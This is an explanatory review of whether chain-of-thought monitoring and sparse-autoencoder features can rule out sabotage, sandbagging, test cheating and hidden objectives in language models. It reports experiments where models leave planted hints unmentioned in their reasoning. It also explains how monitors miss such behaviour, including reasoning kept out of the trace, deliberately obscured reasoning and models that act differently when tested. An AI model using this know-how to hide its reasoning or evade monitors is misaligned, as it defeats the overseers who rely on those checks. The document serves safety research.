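# Can chain-of-thought monitoring or feature decomposition rule out dangerous model behaviour?

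## Reasoning traces, sparse features and what it means to rule a behaviour out

Developers test large language models before release and monitor them afterwards, because a model that answers well may also do things nobody asked for. Besides checking the final answer, they can read the intermediate reasoning that many current models write first. They can also break down the numbers inside the model's neural network into thousands or millions of components and search those for signs of danger. Either method can reveal a problem, but it is harder to determine whether finding nothing is a good reason to think the model is safe.

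Four kinds of behaviour are at issue. A model cheats on a test when it exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for instance by altering the checks its code has to pass. Sabotage is damage disguised as ordinary work, such as a planted bug or falsified data. Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, makes an evaluation understate what the model can do. A hidden objective is a goal the model pursues without disclosing it, and it may not show in any of the model's everyday answers.

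### The chain of thought and its monitors

A model's chain of thought (CoT), also called its reasoning trace, is the text it writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer or action. Researchers first obtained such traces by asking ordinary models to think step by step, which improved their results. Today's reasoning models are trained to produce them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes the usual method, in which reinforcement learning rewards the model for a correct final answer and leaves the trace ungraded. The trace is worth reading because it can then contain material that training would penalise in an answer, including a plan to misbehave.

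Another reason is architectural. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information moves from early layers to late ones as the network computes each token. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so on tasks the model could have done without it.

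The difference affects how much we can infer from a trace that contains no dangerous plan. If a dangerous act needs long planning, and the planning has to appear in readable words, then the absence of a plan is evidence that the model isn't planning the act. If the model just tends to think aloud, the plan may have stayed in the activations, and according to the paper, monitoring then "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety". Even when the model has to reason in words, only some of its reasoning must appear in the trace, and the incriminating part could be missing.

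A CoT monitor is a person or a second model that reads the chain of thought and flags suspect behaviour. Developers can then block the response, swap in a safer action or send the case to a human. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes monitors that see only the trace, only the actions, or all of the messages. Some suspect behaviour has been very easy to catch because the traces contained phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage".

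### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is whether the chain of thought correctly describes the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour from what it sees. The two need different experiments, though people often conflate them. Nobody can observe the "real" computation to compare it with the trace, so faithfulness tests rely on the model's behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a test in which a predictor reads the model's answer and trace on one question, then guesses its answer to a slightly altered question. The score is the gain in accuracy over guessing without the trace. To test monitorability, testers introduce something that changes the model's answer, and a monitor has to detect the influence from the trace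 alone.

A reasoning trace can help a monitor detect errors without accurately explaining how the model reached its answer, and the reverse can also happen. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security holes in code. When they removed a direction associated with identifying a vulnerability from the model's activations, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence, from a small sample, that the stated reasoning step influenced the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses. The jurors had the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer, but they matched the human labels only 42% of the time, while always replying "correct" would have scored 53%. Across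 three tested models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. It accepted one analysis claiming that embedded null characters would cause a buffer overflow, which was impossible because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

Monitorability therefore depends on both the model and the monitor, and a weak monitor can miss what is plainly stated in the trace. A second experiment by Li and colleagues had the opposite result. A monitor correctly identified which answers a planted hint from an authority had changed, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. However, a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have contributed nothing.

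### Activations, features and the residual

The other technique, feature decomposition, starts from activations. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Each number is the activation of one neuron. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, so a search for deception can't rely on finding a single neuron that stands for it. The favoured explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting concepts share dimensions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

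*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of how two concepts can share a single number. Each concept is either present (1) or absent (0), and both are stored as h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that only the first is present, a negative h means that only the second is, and zero is read as neither. The scheme fails only when both are present, because h is then also zero and the result looks exactly as if both were absent. If each concept occurs independently on 1% of inputs, this happens on average once in 10,000 inputs.

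A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active items of a large learned dictionary. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers:

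f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative values to zero, so that most entries of f(x) come out as exactly zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. These directions are the items of the dictionary, and the usual name for them is features. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

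L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term adds up the sizes of the active entries, which pushes the network to use few of them, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. A larger λ makes the description shorter but less accurate. Many recent versions instead penalise the number of active entries or fix it. For one small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time.

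The training loss does not measure whether features are meaningful. After training, a person or a language model labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. It is unclear how much a good label proves. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which other researchers froze part of the autoencoder at random values or kept its directions close to their random starting points. On a standard test of how well labels predict when features are active, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

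The residual, x − x̂, is the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Researchers gauge its importance either by measuring the share of the activations' variance that x̂ captures, or by putting x̂ into the running model in place of x and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Claims about "performance explained" are based on the second method. The drop in performance can be large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one such substitution in a very small model raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 25 to 40.

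The residual has much more structure than noise would. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a simple linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. Some of the residual is fitting error, since the sparsity penalty shrinks even correctly identified features, and some may be structure that no short list of directions can represent. Shi and colleagues also note that in experiments on synthetic data, dictionaries recover frequent features better than rare ones. This is a problem for a safety screen, which is meant to catch behaviours as rare as one in a million conversations. A search through the features inspects only x̂, not the residual.

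A probe avoids that particular gap because it works on x itself, including the residual. It is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. But somebody has to name the property in advance and supply labelled examples. A low probe score is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the information is absent or that it is there in a form the probe cannot use. In the toy code above, the best linear readout of either concept leaves half the variance unexplained however rare the concepts are, although a slightly more complex readout recovers both almost perfectly.

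### The arithmetic of a clean result

One convincing case is enough to detect a behaviour, so a monitor that misses 95% of sabotage is still useful when it catches some. Ruling a behaviour out requires strong evidence that it is absent, so it matters how many cases the monitor misses. The relevant measure is recall, also called the true positive rate, which is the share of truly bad cases that the monitor flags.

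Suppose a developer estimates, before screening, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that the screen never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous. A screen with 90% recall flags 90 of these and passes the other 10 along with the 900 harmless models, so a model that passes has a 10/910 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.1%. With 50% recall, 50 dangerous models pass and the chance is 50/950, or about 5.3%. With 5% recall it is about 9.5%, so a clean result barely lowers the original estimate.

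A clean result multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate). False alarms therefore also weaken a clean result, because harmless models are less likely to pass a screen that flags half of them.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Odds of danger fall by a factor of | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 2 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 0% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0% | 100 | 0.11% |
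| 90% | 50% | 5 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 | 5.8% |

The last two rows both score 0.45 on a common measure of monitorability, which multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases that pass unflagged. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), among others, uses this measure. Yet a clean result from the high-recall screen cuts the odds of the behaviour by a factor nearly three times as large, so someone who wants to rule a behaviour out needs the recall figure by itself.

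Recall per transcript also differs from recall per model. If a monitor catches half of all bad transcripts and its misses are independent, a model that misbehaves ten times has only about a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection. But the misses may well be correlated. If the monitor misses one transcript because the model carries out this kind of sabotage without writing about it, the monitor will miss the other nine for the same reason.

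To check whether a screen's recall is 99%, we can run it on cases known to be bad and count the misses. If there are none, the "rule of three" from medical statistics gives an upper limit on the miss rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This is because, with a true miss rate m, the chance of n catches in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is close to 3/n. No misses in 300 known bad cases therefore bounds the miss rate at about 1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers as 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound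 requires about ten times as many cases.

Testers can apply the same statistics to the model directly, by running it many times and seeing no harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, calculates how much evidence this provides. Suppose 520 test prompts produce no harmful output. If the question is whether the model does harm on 1 prompt in 100 or 1 in 200, this result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the question is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, it multiplies those odds by 0.77, which is close to no evidence. More prompts help, but a test that better separates bad models from acceptable ones helps far more. If a procedure draws out harm from 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean run cuts the odds that the model is bad ninefold, as much as some 4,400 clean prompts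 would in the 1-in-1,000 case. The best argument for reading traces and activations is that, if they sharply separate bad models from good ones, a clean result could be stronger evidence than any feasible amount of ordinary testing.

All of these bounds assume independent trials from the population that matters, so the rule of three covers only cases like the ones tested. This severely limits their use for AI models, because confirmed examples of dangerous models are scarce. Researchers mostly make their own by deliberately training a known flaw into a model, which is then called a "model organism". Three hundred transcripts from one model organism are closer to one case than to 300 independent ones. A planted flaw also may not resemble one that arose unnoticed, especially in a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

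## The proposal to rule out danger without explaining most of the model

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is a written debate from December 2023, on the forum LessWrong, about whether anyone could learn enough about a model's internals to call it safe. The debaters were Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Neel Nanda, who studied model internals at Google DeepMind. Oliver Habryka moderated. Many of the claims are guesses, and the speakers usually say so.

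Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to understand a network by matching small parts of it to steps of an algorithm that a person can follow, then assembling the steps into an account of the whole. Sparse autoencoders are one of their tools. Greenblatt complained that the explanations people had produced accounted for too little of what makes models perform well. He also raised the possibility that this might not matter, because a method could perhaps rule out a dangerous behaviour without explaining most of the model. He was sceptical of that too, but he wanted somebody to test it.

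### How much is enough

To score an explanation, researchers replace part of the model with whatever the explanation predicts that part will do. They then measure the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and compare it with the loss of some crude baseline. For a single component, the baseline is often the component's average output, a substitution called mean ablation. For a whole model it can be a predictor that knows only how common each word is. The performance explained is then

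(L_baseline − L_explanation) / (L_baseline − L_model)

This is 0% for an explanation no better than the baseline and 100% for one that works as well as the model itself.

Suppose a baseline has a loss of 5.00, an older and weaker model reaches 2.06, and a stronger model reaches 2.00. If an explanation of the stronger model predicts text exactly as well as the weaker model does, it scores (5.00 − 2.06) / (5.00 − 2.00) = 2.94 / 3.00, or 98%. Even with that score, the explanation may omit everything that sets the stronger model apart. If the stronger model is the first one able to plan sabotage, the machinery for doing so could be entirely in the missing 2%.

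| Loss with the explanation in place | Performance explained | Share of the gap between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 50% | none |
| 2.30 | 90% | none |
| 2.06 | 98% | none |
| 2.03 | 99% | 50% |
| 2.003 | 99.9% | 95% |

Shlegeris made the same point about real models. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over mean ablation, so an explanation can score highly without including any of the parts "that are actually smart". Greenblatt estimated that an explanation scoring below 98% would degrade GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, so he wanted about 99%. He called this napkin math and said he should double-check his numbers. The exact threshold is therefore uncertain, but the argument requires only that successive models differ by a small fraction of the total improvement over the baseline. He also allowed that a 98% explanation might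 happen to include a lot that is specific to GPT-4, but we can't determine from the score whether it does.

Greenblatt preferred to convert the loss into the compute needed to train a model that does only as well as the explanation. If the stronger model in the example took ten times as much compute as the weaker one, the 98% explanation corresponds to a tenth of the stronger model's training compute. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, suspects that the same score also leaves more unexplained in a better model. He writes that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its output a great deal, while if 95% of GPT-4's were destroyed, the remaining 5% could still get most of the common predictions roughly right.

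In 2023, explanations of even single components were very far from 99%. An induction head, for example, is a part of the network that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" comes up again, it predicts "B". Shlegeris guessed that code doing strictly this would recover perhaps 10–20% of what such a head contributes, and Greenblatt thought the figure about right given Redwood's experiments. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses the copying of earlier words. His students could account for 77% of its effect, or 30–40% with a more specific explanation.

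Nanda found the 98% argument compelling but didn't accept the conclusion. He replied that much of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that matters for safety comes from "a few crucial places" where only GPT-4 gets something right, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. If so, researchers could explain those places well and leave the rest. Nanda had earlier suggested scoring explanations by how much of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 they close, and Shlegeris had answered that this only rescales the old measure. In the invented example, using the weaker model as the baseline turns 99% into 50%, but somebody still has to decide what score is high enough.

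Shlegeris did think the hope was testable. Researchers could choose a task on which a large model is vastly better than a small one, and try to find an explanation that gets the small model 80% of the way to the large one's performance. Greenblatt's version used a set of interview-level programming problems. By his figures, GPT-4 solved 50% of them and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and an explanation that reached 40% would impress him. He doubted that anyone could get there, because writing a working program involves a lot of the model, so the "few places" may not be few. This seems to me the right test of Nanda's reply, because the explanation has to help where the weaker model fails.

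Nanda also questioned the measurement. Swapping out a component puts the rest of the network into states that did not occur in training. It can upset a step that rescales the activations, or remove a head whose output another head was partly cancelling. Some of the lost performance would then come from this disruption rather than from a poor understanding of the component. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this, since a wrong explanation would also lower the score. Greenblatt suggested compensating for the disruption by retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, or by fitting a linear function on top of it. He noted that this has its own difficulties. An obvious one is that the retrained parts might relearn whatever the explanation left out. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if an unexplained half of the performance came from a genuinely different algorithm.

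### Excluding a behaviour with little understanding

Greenblatt observed in the dialogue that people can already "rule out problematic thinking to a considerable degree" by reading a chain of thought, without understanding much. A person who reads a trace doesn't know how the network chose any of the words, but can still see that the model was fixing a bug rather than hiding one. The proposal is that a feature dictionary might work the same way. An auditor would look through the active features, find none related to deception or sabotage, and conclude that neither was taking place, even though nobody could say how the network computed or used those features.

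Greenblatt himself objected that there is no particular reason to expect the dangerous part to show up in the dictionary, "as opposed to having lots of interesting stuff in the residual". The most direct form of this worry is about the dictionary's reconstruction error, which researchers have since measured in large models. But the labels for features that are in the dictionary are also incomplete. Greenblatt's example is neurons that respond to French text. A model may have many of these, and they can't all do the same thing, so "responds to French" leaves out most of what makes each one useful. If you guessed a neuron's value from the label and subtracted the guess from the true value, the remainder would still carry a lot of information. Similarly, a feature with a harmless label might also do something the label doesn't mention.

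The comparison with reading a trace has another weakness. A model that reasons in text takes its own words as input, so the text is part of the computation. A sparse autoencoder is separate from the model, which runs on the full activation x whether or not the dictionary can express it, so a dangerous computation need not pass through the listed features.

Explaining only part of a model could still provide good evidence about whether it is dangerous. Greenblatt said this would depend on how researchers sample the components they explain and on how many components would reveal the scheming. If researchers understand a random 10% of components and scheming is recognisable in only one component, they have a 90% chance of missing it. If it is recognisable in any of twenty, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In practice, though, the sample is hardly ever random, because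 people explain the parts that are easiest to explain.

In a comment under the dialogue, John Wentworth proposed a different way to rule things out. If a small set of variables almost completely determines part of a model's behaviour, then everything outside the set is irrelevant to that part, and researchers can say so before they understand the mechanism. He thought the variables would have to determine the behaviour with about 99% precision, and sometimes far more. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the field was already looking for such sets, but that nobody had reached 99% with a small set, even for only part of a model's behaviour.

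Greenblatt doubted that even a complete explanation of a network would rule out scheming, or deceptive alignment, in which a model with goals of its own behaves well to avoid correction. If researchers translated the network into an enormous program in which every variable had a human meaning and each part made sense by itself, the parts might still interact in unforeseen ways and carry out a scheme that is visible in none of them. The exception would be a program with a very clean organisation, which he thought very unlikely. He therefore didn't expect this kind of evidence to shift his odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten.

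A screen with 90% recall and no false alarms achieves a tenfold shift. That is valuable, but it wouldn't be enough by itself if the harm were a catastrophe. The tenfold figure is Greenblatt's judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. He thought it could be much easier to provide strong evidence that a model is deceptive, because understanding its internals might help researchers construct inputs that make it misbehave openly.

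Tests on models with a known flaw might replace some of this guesswork, but Shlegeris argued that it is hard to make them fair. If a team builds a scheming model using only simple methods, such as training it on examples of bad behaviour, the model could be much easier to detect than one that came to scheme by itself. A team free to use any method can optimise the model to defeat the detection method, even if that method would have caught a natural schemer. He saw no test design that avoided both problems. Auditors have since tested models with planted flaws.

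Habryka suggested a more modest use, in which researchers would look for obvious scheming that never appears in the chain of thought. For instance, they could ask an innocuous question and see whether components associated with deception become active. He accepted that this would miss most deception. Greenblatt would have trained a probe instead. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, though he would trust a sparse autoencoder feature somewhat more if researchers found one. He expected deception to split into many smaller, subtler features that blend into ordinary social reasoning. If he is right, an auditor who finds the feature labelled "deception" inactive has checked only part of the concept.

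The participants reached no consensus. At the end Greenblatt regretted that they hadn't even found the point on which their disagreement turned.

### Listing every feature

A more ambitious plan, now called enumerative safety, would leave no residual by listing every feature in the model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an Anthropic paper that studies very small networks, argues that to be confident a model will never deliberately deceive, it would help to "identify and enumerate over all features". To say that no part of a network does a certain thing, you need a complete list of its parts. With that list, researchers could begin to show that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. They could also find dangers that nobody had thought to look for, which a probe can't find.

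The list is hard to complete because of superposition. In a network without it, each feature would have its own neuron, and listing the neurons would be enough. The paper describes three ways forward: train models that have no superposition, use a large dictionary to find the features of an ordinary model after training, or train models with less superposition so that a dictionary can find their features more easily. It warns that all three look very difficult for a large, competitive model. Sparse autoencoders take the second approach, in which nobody knows beforehand how many features there are to find. The paper notes that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of its authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. It suggests that the dictionary might have to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer it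 describes.

Even a long list of features has to hold beyond the data used to build it. *Toy Models of Superposition* observes that features occurring together are often arranged tidily, so the model's behaviour on a narrow range of inputs may be quite easy to understand. The paper treats such local descriptions as insufficient for safety, which requires an account covering every input the model might receive, including unfamiliar ones.

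The plan also assumes that features are the units in which the model computes. In a comment on the dialogue, Bushnaq offers the counterexample of an imaginary network that draws animals using fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder applied to its activations would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because those are the clusters in the data, although the drawing part of the network has no concept of a giraffe. With the right values for the fifty variables, the network would draw a unicorn, which may not be in the list of features. A dangerous plan could similarly be an unusual combination of ordinary variables.

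Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models perform a huge number of different tasks but only about one at a time, so sparse features suit them much better than they suit the animal network. Sam Marks reported an experiment on a related worry, that autoencoders merely pick up patterns in the text. He and his collaborators trained autoencoders on a small language model, then on a copy with randomised weights. The features from the random copy looked much worse, and most were active on over 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. This is some evidence that good features reflect what the network has learned, but it doesn't show that the network computes with them. The essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* concludes that the strong versions of the assumptions behind enumeration are probably false, and that weaker versions are probably true. A guarantee about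 every feature seems to need the strong versions.

In the 2023 dialogue, Nanda was "fairly pessimistic" about enumerative safety, which he thought would require explaining something like 99.9% of performance. In the invented example, explaining 99.9% still leaves a twentieth of the gap between the two models unaccounted for. Shlegeris didn't think there was a single threshold. He said what matters is how much a clean result shifts the odds that the model is safe, as a function of the proportion explained. Nobody in the discussion had an estimate of that function.

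### What a safety case would have to show

In 2024 Anthropic sketched how a developer might use features to argue that a highly capable model is safe. The sketch takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The imagined model is capable enough that its developers can't rule out that it will sabotage their work, hide abilities during tests or undermine oversight. All of the evidence is hypothetical, written as if the experiments had turned out well.

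The developers first train dictionaries on every layer. They list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans, and have a weaker, trusted model label the features and pick out those that match. They also instruct or steer the model to misbehave and note which features become active. People then sort the features they have found into moderate and high concern. If a high-concern feature becomes active during deployment, the session ends, and researchers examine what happened where the user agreement allows it. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model.

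To test separately for hidden abilities, the developers look for features that track whether the model treats a statement as true. They use these features to make the model believe either that it is being tested or that it is talking to a real user with nobody watching. If it performs no better in the second case, they take this as evidence that it wasn't deliberately underperforming. They never use the features in training, because that could teach the model to avoid activating them.

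None of this requires an explanation of most of the model's performance. The sketch claims only that harmful reasoning of the relevant kind will activate some of the features on the watch list, not that the features correctly describe the model's computations. It works out the 2023 proposal in detail, and its case for safety relies on validating the method rather than explaining the model. The developers test their method on three model organisms that they consider representative of the most plausible forms of malign AI. In each one, features of concern have to be active in every instance of bad behaviour and inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off has to prevent the behaviour. A red team then tries to build misaligned models that get past the whole procedure.

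Even if the three models were independent draws from the population of dangerous models, three successes out of three would only bound the miss rate below 63% with 95% confidence. They aren't random draws, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that real misalignment may arise through mechanisms unlike those in the test models. The red-team exercise has the same problem, since good test models are hard to make and the defenders may tune their method to the few they have.

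The sketch offers an ingenious way of dealing with missing features. Its developers estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular context triggers, and how many repetitions the dictionary needs to learn a feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backdoor takes 500 examples and a feature takes 50 repetitions. A dictionary trained on a random tenth of the model's training data would then see about 50 examples of the backdoor, which should be just enough to learn it. The developers expect deliberate backdoors to need fewer examples than flaws that arise naturally, so a dictionary that can learn the backdoor should also learn the natural flaws. But if a feature takes 5,000 repetitions, even all of the training data would not be enough. Anthropic conceded that the real numbers might be like this, which would make it impractical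 to rule out missing features.

Other problems would remain even with a complete dictionary of features. A feature for harmful intent will probably also be active when the model writes about Voldemort, so a sensitive alarm would often go off in harmless conversations. Harm may also depend on how features combine. Over a very long context, the model's representations might shift until the feature labels are no longer accurate. Anthropic thought that none of the sketches in the post fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

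In May 2025 Nanda, writing in a personal capacity, went further and said he no longer believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He was responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. Nanda accepted that it would be harder for a deceptive model to fake its internal processes than its answers. But the tools that read those processes make errors and miss things, and there is no ground truth to check them against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside cleaner structure. He guessed that deception would be in the clean part but couldn't be sure. In his view, failing to find deception tells us little, because nobody knows whether ruling it out would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%.

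His claim is about superintelligent systems, and he was just as doubtful that testing a model from the outside could be highly reliable. He still wanted interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, since a method that misses a lot is useful if it catches problems the others miss. For the powerful systems that come before superintelligence, he thought monitoring the chain of thought was probably an easier place to start, because a model working at the limit of its ability likely has to write down intermediate steps.

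### Reasoning that has to pass through text

That last point is the other main reason for optimism. Korbak and colleagues call it the "externalized reasoning property", meaning that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can understand what it writes. The transformer's architecture supports the first claim, but the second depends on training. Models tend to use words as people do because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but nothing in the architecture stops a model from giving its tokens private meanings.

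Researchers can calculate, or at least bound, how much a model can work out before it has to write something down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step such as a written token. They break the network into elementary operations on at most two numbers and count the operations in the longest chain where each has to wait for the one before. Operations done in parallel don't lengthen the chain. For example, adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the additions can be done in pairs.

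The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first layer multiplies and then sets negative values to zero, which takes 2 steps. The second layer takes 4 steps: it multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and sets negative values to zero (1). The output multiplies and adds, which takes 3 more, so the depth is at most 9 steps. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, the same method gives a depth of at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, or 4,490 at the maximum context length. The limit for the largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters, is 11,662.

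Under the formula, doubling the context length adds only 8 steps to the small model's hidden depth, but every token the model writes and reads back gives it another complete pass through the network. Theory suggests that some problems need these extra passes. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of low depth can't solve certain planning problems, however wide they are. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't show how large a plan fits into 4,490 steps, and nobody has worked out how much scheming that many steps would allow. The step counts are also upper limits, and a model may be able to use far fewer.

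The argument supports a clean result only if the harm requires long serial reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the most severe risks, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, which requires planning and avoiding detection. But they leave the question open, and they expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more in their activations.

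The reasoning trace also has to stay readable. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward legible reasoning, and in earlier experiments language models drifted away from ordinary English under such rewards. Training the trace to look good is also risky, because the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while its decisions depend on computation the trace doesn't show. Training a model to give pleasant answers may affect its reasoning indirectly, since the same weights often produce both the trace and the answer. A model with information about the monitor might also obscure its reasoning on purpose.

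Finally, text has to be the only way back to the early layers. Designs that feed activations into the next step without turning them into words remove this limit, so there is no longer the same reason to expect a plan in the trace. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) proposes that developers report a version of the depth measure, which outsiders could calculate from the design before training starts. A step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there, nobody has since added new kinds of output, and nobody has modified the model to treat the output as another type of data. By this measure, depth in open-weight models has risen slowly in recent years, mostly along with the number of layers.

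Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the depth unchanged even if it makes the trace illegible, which is an acknowledged limitation of the measure. A low figure therefore supports the claim that long reasoning must go through the text, but does not show that a monitor will understand it. It also does not rule out harm that takes little reasoning. A model may need many written steps to plan an escape, but a single pass may be enough for it to favour one answer over another, and the reason need not appear in the text.

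## Influences on an answer that the reasoning does not mention: from planted hints to medical diagnosis

The simplest way to test whether a model's written reasoning omits something important is to plant an influence on its answer, because the experimenter then knows what the reasoning should mention. The experimenter asks a question without a hint, then with a hint pointing to some answer, and looks at the cases where the model switches to that answer. If the reasoning justifies the switch without mentioning the hint, anyone monitoring it gets the wrong explanation. The hint is a harmless stand-in for something like a decision to fail a test on purpose.

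### Hints in multiple-choice questions

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few solved examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for the choice. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

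Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favours an answer and grading code that reveals the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For a hint stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

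These rates depend heavily on the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, marked the correct option in each worked example with a black square, then put a square beside a possibly wrong option in the real question. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, switched to the marked option, it acknowledged the square 3% of the time. The reasoning models acknowledged it more often, at 17% for Qwen, 25% for DeepSeek and 35% for Gemini. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models acknowledged a correct hint more than 80% of the time if it came as an equation they had to work out, but often less than 10% if it just stated the answer.

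*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and any short account of a large computation has to omit a lot. But a monitor misses the influence whether the trace is misleading or merely incomplete. A more serious objection is that the early experiments were too easy.

### Hints that take work to use

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind objected in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model can copy an answer from a hint without any written reasoning. Its trace may therefore be a rationalisation, written after the network has reached the answer. They expected a different result if the model had to reason in writing to use the hint.

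*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a later replication, compared three versions of hard science questions. The first had no hint and was used to measure how often models chose a particular wrong answer by chance. The second gave that answer in a metadata tag, and the third gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. Models followed the metadata hint without mentioning it, but the unmentioned influence disappeared when the hint required multi-step arithmetic. In other tests, the researchers asked models to evade a monitor, and the models succeeded only with detailed instructions on how to do it or with repeated attempts.

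METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a larger version of this test in August 2025, described in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. The models answered difficult maths problems with whole-number answers, so they couldn't get them right by picking an option at random. For each model, METR kept only the problems that the model failed in all ten attempts. If the model then answered correctly with a clue in the prompt, it had almost certainly used the clue.

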